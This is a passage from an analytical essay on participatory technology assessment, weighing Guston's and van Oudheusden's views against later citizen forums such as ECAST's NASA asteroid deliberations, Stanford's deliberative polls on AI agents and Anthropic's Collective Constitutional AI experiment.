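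Van Oudheusden's position also has a difficulty, because someone has to choose the topic and invite the participants. He acknowledged that organising a deliberation is an exercise of power. In his 2014 article, he proposed letting participants negotiate the basic approach at the start, and judging success by whether the discussions met stated democratic standards such as fairness and reciprocity. He also wanted organisers to record discussions, look for recurring patterns in how people dealt with one another, and show participants the results in time to change course. But someone still has to convene the negotiation, and it will favour people who like negotiating.

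A workable standard is whether participants can change terms they find problematic. Danish panels have some of this power through the questions they draft. The forum's organisers could have given its panels more of it by reading the online transcripts between meetings and asking the panels whether to widen the agenda to cover environmental risks.

Guston might not object to this. In *Response to "Degrees of Freedom"*, Guston (2014) commented on a short story about software that guides people to a collective decision. He asked what laws were "being embedded in the code" and whether the system was as neutral as its makers suggested. Van Oudheusden had asked much the same question about participatory technology assessment, and he returned to it with two colleagues. In *Making the invisible visible*, Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) argue that the value judgements built into technology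 assessment often stay hidden.

### Whose learning counts

Guston and van Oudheusden both wanted people to learn, but van Oudheusden wanted the learning to be mutual. The forum's knowledge questions tested only the citizens, although Guston had also asked what the experts and organisers learned when he evaluated the 1997 Boston panel. If the public's scores go up and nobody checks whether the experts learned anything, the exercise looks a lot like the one-way teaching of the deficit view, which worried van Oudheusden.

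Hennen gives a strong reason to measure what citizens learn. He argues that "layperson" and "expert" are complementary roles, so people can form a lay perspective on a technology only in response to expert knowledge. A perspective untouched by experts would amount to "not having a clue" and would leave people wholly dependent on experts, whereas learning enables them to judge for themselves. His argument gives no reason to leave out what experts learn, however. The Arizona centre had a little evidence of this from NanoFutures, where members of one laboratory said that discussing a scene had helped students see where their work might lead. But the students had learned about the prospects of their own field, not about what the public valued.

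Counting learning as success also risks making success too easy to achieve. Nearly everyone who is given background reading, plenty of time and access to experts will learn something. In *Learning in, through, and about participatory technology assessment*, van Oudheusden (2014) sought to answer people who asked what they could learn from NanoSoc now that it was over. He pointed to the tensions over the project's terms and aims, and over the conflicting roles of its researchers. These lessons are useful, but if any learning by anyone counts, NanoSoc was also a success, even though it changed nothing at the two institutes.

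Hennen's argument suggests a stricter test. He values learning because it lets lay people make informed judgements, which ordinary polls rarely capture because many respondents have never thought about the subject. Learning is then necessary for success but not sufficient. On this reasoning, the forum's organisers should have checked whether participants learned things that bore on their recommendations.

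Hennen also expects participatory assessment to inform public debate and make politics more responsive. He asks critics to be realistic about this, because independent scientific advice seldom has a visible effect on decisions either. But he reports that in a European comparison of 16 participatory procedures, those with no institutional link to decisions, such as ones that academics ran on their own initiative, got little response. The 2008 forum was of this kind, so Hennen's defence is stronger for bodies like the Danish Board of Technology than for the forum Guston was defending. Guston had warned after the Boston panel that future panels needed to work for influence.

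### Consensus and conflict

Van Oudheusden later turned his doubts about consensus into a proposal. In *Participation Beyond Consensus?*, Van Bouwel and van Oudheusden (2017) argue that consensus conferences and participatory technology assessments emphasise agreement so strongly that conflict seems illegitimate. They draw on agonistic theories of democracy, which treat conflict as a normal and permanent part of politics. They also use the idea of "meta-consensus", in which people agree about what is in dispute and which positions are reasonable without agreeing on the answer. In their view, organisers who valued conflict more would help participants learn from one another and express their disagreements clearly.

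The agreement at the forum was probably genuine, since most participants endorsed their panel's report. But readers cannot learn from a report made up of agreed recommendations what the few people who held back would have said. Danish reports partly avoid this problem because they also record remaining differences.

Hennen would reply that some views ought to disappear during deliberation, since he regards eliminating naive or poorly grounded ideas as a basic feature of the process and not a distortion of what lay people think. This argument is reasonable when a panel has examined an idea and found it weak. It doesn't apply to the environmental questions at the forum, because the moderators ruled them out before the participants could discuss whether they were well grounded.

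Recording disagreement also makes a panel's report harder for officials to act on than a list of agreed recommendations would be, and panels already struggle to get officials' attention. Van Bouwel and van Oudheusden base their case on political philosophy, studies of science and technology, and their own involvement in such events. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same topic to two similar sets of panels, asking one set for agreed recommendations and the other for an account of its disagreements, and comparing what the participants, the experts and the officials who read the reports had learned.

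## Later citizen forums and public deliberation on AI, 2012 to 2026

The 2008 forum had two weaknesses that better planning might have avoided. No agency had asked for its advice, and its organisers decided what was on topic. Some of Guston's colleagues at Arizona State University have since worked on both problems.

### The ECAST network

In 2010 a group that included the university's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes, the Museum of Science in Boston and Sclove's Loka Institute proposed a new American institution for participatory technology assessment. The group's first choice was to place it in Congress, inside a revived OTA. Its alternative was a partnership of universities, science museums and think tanks, which became the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST). In *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments*, Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues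 (2021) count 40 deliberations in 18 American cities over the network's first decade, with about 2,100 participants. They belong to the network themselves, and they include Sarewitz, Guston's co-author on real-time technology assessment.

ECAST took its basic format from World Wide Views, a method of the Danish Board of Technology in which groups of about 100 people at many sites discuss the same questions for a day. The network first used it in 2012, when four American cities joined a 25-country consultation on biodiversity. It later added work before and after the day itself, so a full project now has three phases:

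1. Problem framing. Organisers bring together 15 to 20 citizens in each of two or three places and ask about their hopes and concerns, with very little background information. Only afterwards do they introduce issues from the academic literature. Experts and interest groups then meet to consider what the citizens said and advise on the questions and materials.
2. Deliberation. Some 80 to 100 people, who have had an information packet for two weeks, meet for a day at a science museum or similar place. They sit at tables of six to eight with a facilitator. For each topic they watch a short video, discuss it, complete a group task and fill in individual worksheets.
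3. Results and integration. Organisers show early results to experts and officials, ask what they should analyse further, and then publish their findings.

The first phase partly addresses van Oudheusden's complaint, because lay people can influence the agenda before anyone writes the briefing materials. But organisers still choose the topic and decide which concerns to carry forward.

ECAST also gave up on consensus. Weller, Farooque and Govani (2021), in *Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?*, explain that each table votes but participants also write down their private views, so officials can see where people disagree. The main drawback is less depth, since ECAST participants deliberate for one day, whereas the 2008 forum took more than 40 hours.

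### The NASA asteroid forum

In July 2013 NASA asked for ideas to help plan its Asteroid Initiative, which included a mission to capture an asteroid. ECAST proposed citizen deliberations, and NASA agreed under an arrangement that required the agency to stay involved.

In 2014, 186 people took part in one-day forums in Boston and Phoenix. The organisers screened applicants to limit the number of space experts and advocates. They also ran a six-week online forum, but according to CSPO's *Participatory Technology Assessment*, a summary by the Arizona consortium, its participants selected themselves. The online forum is therefore a poorer guide to what the wider public would think.

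NASA was choosing between two methods of capturing the asteroid and wanted to know how participants reasoned as well as what they preferred. The organisers therefore collected written reasons for each vote, notes from observers at the tables and recordings of the discussions. NASA managers later found this material useful when critics suggested that people had preferred one method because they didn't understand the choice.

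The participants almost unanimously favoured the method that would also develop technology for voyages to Mars and help protect the Earth from asteroids, and NASA chose the same one. Kaplan and colleagues say that NASA considered the citizens' views and that its choice was consistent with them, but also that the decision rested on many technical factors. NASA might have made the same choice without the forum.

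There is better evidence for a second effect. Participants put more weight on defending the Earth from asteroids than officials had expected. NASA created an office for planetary defence in 2015, and one of its officials said at a public event in 2018 that the forum had influenced the decision. One official's recollection can't establish how much the forum mattered, but the organisers of the 2008 forum had no comparable evidence of influence. Unlike ECAST, which had an audience before it started, they had to look for one after their panels had finished.

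Kaplan and colleagues concede, however, that NASA's priorities framed the discussion too narrowly. Participants were better placed to compare two ways of catching an asteroid than to ask whether NASA should catch one at all.

ECAST made the opposite choice with solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In 2017 Harvard scientists planning a field experiment approached the network about a deliberation on it. The organisers were wary of helping a contested project win public acceptance, so they found separate funding for broader forums, where participants could say that such research should not go ahead at all. This made the forums more independent, but they had no traceable effect on any decision. Kaplan and colleagues regard this tension between independence and influence as unresolved. It also separates Guston's concerns from van Oudheusden's,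 since a sponsor ready to use the results will usually want a say in the questions.

### Driverless cars and American science

ECAST tested its open approach to framing in 2017, when 23 people in two Maryland cities discussed driverless cars. With little prompting, they raised many of the issues that the organisers had found in the academic literature, along with some new ones, but they ranked the issues differently from the experts. In 2019 the network held larger forums with 317 participants in four cities. The regional transport council that hosted the Buffalo forum used the results of a session on local issues in its planning for automated vehicles.

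ECAST had designed and scheduled five deliberations on nuclear waste for the Department of Energy, but a change of president led to their cancellation. A public policy professor at Boise State University who had studied such projects concluded that agencies need permanent engagement offices instead of one-off experiments. The professor's comments appeared in *Thinking Like A Citizen* (2021), a set of replies to Weller and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology.

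The network's most recent forums were about American science. On 3 October 2026, 238 people met in Boston, Phoenix and Charleston, West Virginia. They discussed which research the public should fund, who should do it, who should decide and who should oversee it, according to CSPO's *American Science@250*. In smaller discussions that May, participants had been deeply sceptical of the federal government's ability to make decisions about science. The organisers plan to publish their final report in May 2027.

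### Guston on AI

Guston's 2011 article is about nanotechnology and human enhancement, so applying its tests to AI extends his argument. He spoke about AI himself on 16 April 2026, in a talk on "AI, work, and the public good" hosted by the civic group Arizona Talks at a Phoenix brewery. According to ASU News' *Guston's remarks on AI lead new salon format for Arizona Talks*, he emphasised that technologies result from human choices and, like laws, are part of how people structure society. He called the evening part of a "larger, urgent civic dialogue we need to be having about AI".

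That is a clear call for public engagement, but not for any particular form of it. Guston had earlier chaired the committee for Miles Brundage's doctoral dissertation (2019), which applied ideas from responsible innovation, a field close to anticipatory governance, to the governance of AI.

### Stanford's forums on AI

AI companies have sponsored several public deliberations. Malkin and Alnemr describe projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. One of the broadest recent examples is the Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in November 2025 with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The forum was about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for instance by making a purchase.

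The lab used Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample of people study balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Surveys before and after the process measure how their opinions change. The forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, met online. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials.

Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were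 dealing with an AI agent.

This forum drew a much broader group of people than the one in 2008, which finished with 74 people and very few Republicans. It also ran its online discussion better. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three earlier polls on the same Stanford platform, describes groups of 5 to 12 people with an automated moderator. Speakers join a visible queue and can talk for up to 45 seconds per turn. Participants also draft and rank questions for experts. These rules would have prevented much of the confusion that people complained about in 2008. But 45 seconds is not long to develop an argument, and equal turns don't guarantee that people respond to one another.

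Learning is harder to judge because Stanford's and Meta's summaries describe participants' conclusions in words and give no figures for what participants knew or thought beforehand. Participants may already have preferred agents that ask before acting, in which case that finding is weak evidence about the effect of deliberation.

An earlier Stanford forum provides better evidence of change. In October 2023 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on a forum about the principles that should guide AI chatbots. It had 1,545 participants in 166 small groups, plus a control group in each country that did not deliberate. The lab's 2024 report estimates the forum's effect by subtracting the change in the control group from the change among participants, a method called difference in differences. For example, if support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants and by four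 in the control group, the estimated effect would be six points.

The comparison with a control group fills the most important gap in Cobb's study, which had none. Stanford CDDRL, the lab's parent centre, reported that participants became more positive about AI, especially those who had been unfamiliar with it, and that the views of users and non-users moved closer together. But the comparison measures the effect of the whole forum and can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the reading and the expert sessions, so Cobb's question about whether deliberation is necessary remains open.

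The Industry-Wide Forum is weakest on outcomes and framing. The companies said they valued the results, but the public summaries record no decision that any of them changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. That may well be true, but it is not evidence that the forum influenced Cohere.

The companies also had a large part in choosing the subject. Before the event, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". Meta lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both questions assume that companies will build agents. Participants could ask for limits, but the guiding questions did not include anything like ECAST's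 option of saying no.

Proposals from public bodies can set the agenda instead. In October 2025 the same lab held a poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Specific legal proposals give participants something definite to accept or reject, but 52 people is a small sample for judging opinion in a state.

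### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether members of the public could write a "constitution" for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models partly on such a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. It ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group that later helped to check the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing materials.

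According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the organisers invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers then combined similar statements and rewrote the ones with broad support as principles for training.

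Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public's constitution and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social categories and performed equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment compared only one public constitution with one company constitution, so it is stronger evidence that public input is practical than that the public writes better rules.

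By Guston's standards, the experiment had broad participation but little deliberation. Participants voted on short statements without discussing them with one another, so they had little opportunity to learn or to hear the reasons for views they opposed. Under the definition of deliberation that Guston's defence relies on, the experiment was closer to an opinion poll whose respondents could write some of the questions. Participants did have more control over the framing than participants had in the Industry-Wide Forum, because they could propose rules that nobody at Anthropic had thought of. However, the researchers decided which statements to merge and how to word them.

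The experiment was strongest on outcomes, because the organisers knew beforehand that they would train a model on the answers. It had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is a modest result for 1,000 people's input, but it is traceable, and the 2008 forum never had a traceable result.

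### Why the 2008 results may not carry over to AI

More than half of the participants in 2008 began with no opinion on the risks and benefits of the technologies they discussed. Many people who join a forum on AI have already used AI. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that large majorities of participants in one Stanford deliberation had used generative AI beforehand. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after.

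This affects several of the 2008 findings. People who already have opinions may change them less than people forming them for the first time. They may also put more pressure on one another, so Cobb's failure to find polarization cascades gives limited reassurance about a forum on AI and jobs. But people who use AI at work or school bring experience that nobody could have had of brain implants in 2008. Organisers would miss this experience if they tested only whether participants had learned what the experts know.

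AI can also change while a forum is under way. ECAST projects take between 18 months and three years. Even the 2026 forums on American science, which are quicker, will take a year from the first public discussions to the final report. A briefing document on what AI agents can do could be out of date by the time participants' recommendations reach anyone. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* makes the related point that companies are deploying agents while the debate about them continues, so some decisions are in effect already being made.

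Some questions will still matter after a particular model is replaced. Whether an agent should need permission to spend its user's money is partly a question about who should be in control, so an answer may still be useful when agents become more capable. But people might reasonably demand fewer approvals from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. To account for this, organisers could ask participants what evidence would change their minds, and repeat the same questions at regular intervals. Stanford planned another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, which would allow some comparison if the lab kept part of the questionnaire the same.

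### The objection that engagement obstructs research

Some critics think there is already too much consultation about new technologies. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this argument in the *Boston Globe* in 2015, though he was writing about bioethics in general, not citizen forums. He argued that ethicists should mostly get out of the way of biomedical research, because it saves so many lives that even a year's delay to an effective treatment does great harm, and because predictions about a technology's distant effects are usually unreliable.

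The argument applies fairly strongly to calls for wide public engagement. "Wide" has no obvious threshold, so opponents of a project can always say that the public has not been consulted enough. The people who would benefit from the research are also hard to invite, because many of them don't yet know that they will need it.

A policy analyst at the American Institute of Physics raised a milder version of the same concern in a reply to Weller and colleagues. He asked how much extra burden and complexity forums should add to decisions. He also questioned whether the public, already overwhelmed with requests for feedback, wants to advise on technical choices inside government, or whether experts only imagine that it does. He did not think participation was fatally flawed, but he wanted its supporters to take its long and mixed history more seriously.

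These are good reasons not to require a forum before every research project, but much weaker objections to the forums described here, which could only advise. NASA got its citizens' views in time for a decision it was going to make anyway. Companies continued to release AI agents before, during and after the Industry-Wide Forum. The objections would be stronger if a government made research wait for public approval. The government would then need to say in advance how much engagement was enough and when it had to end.
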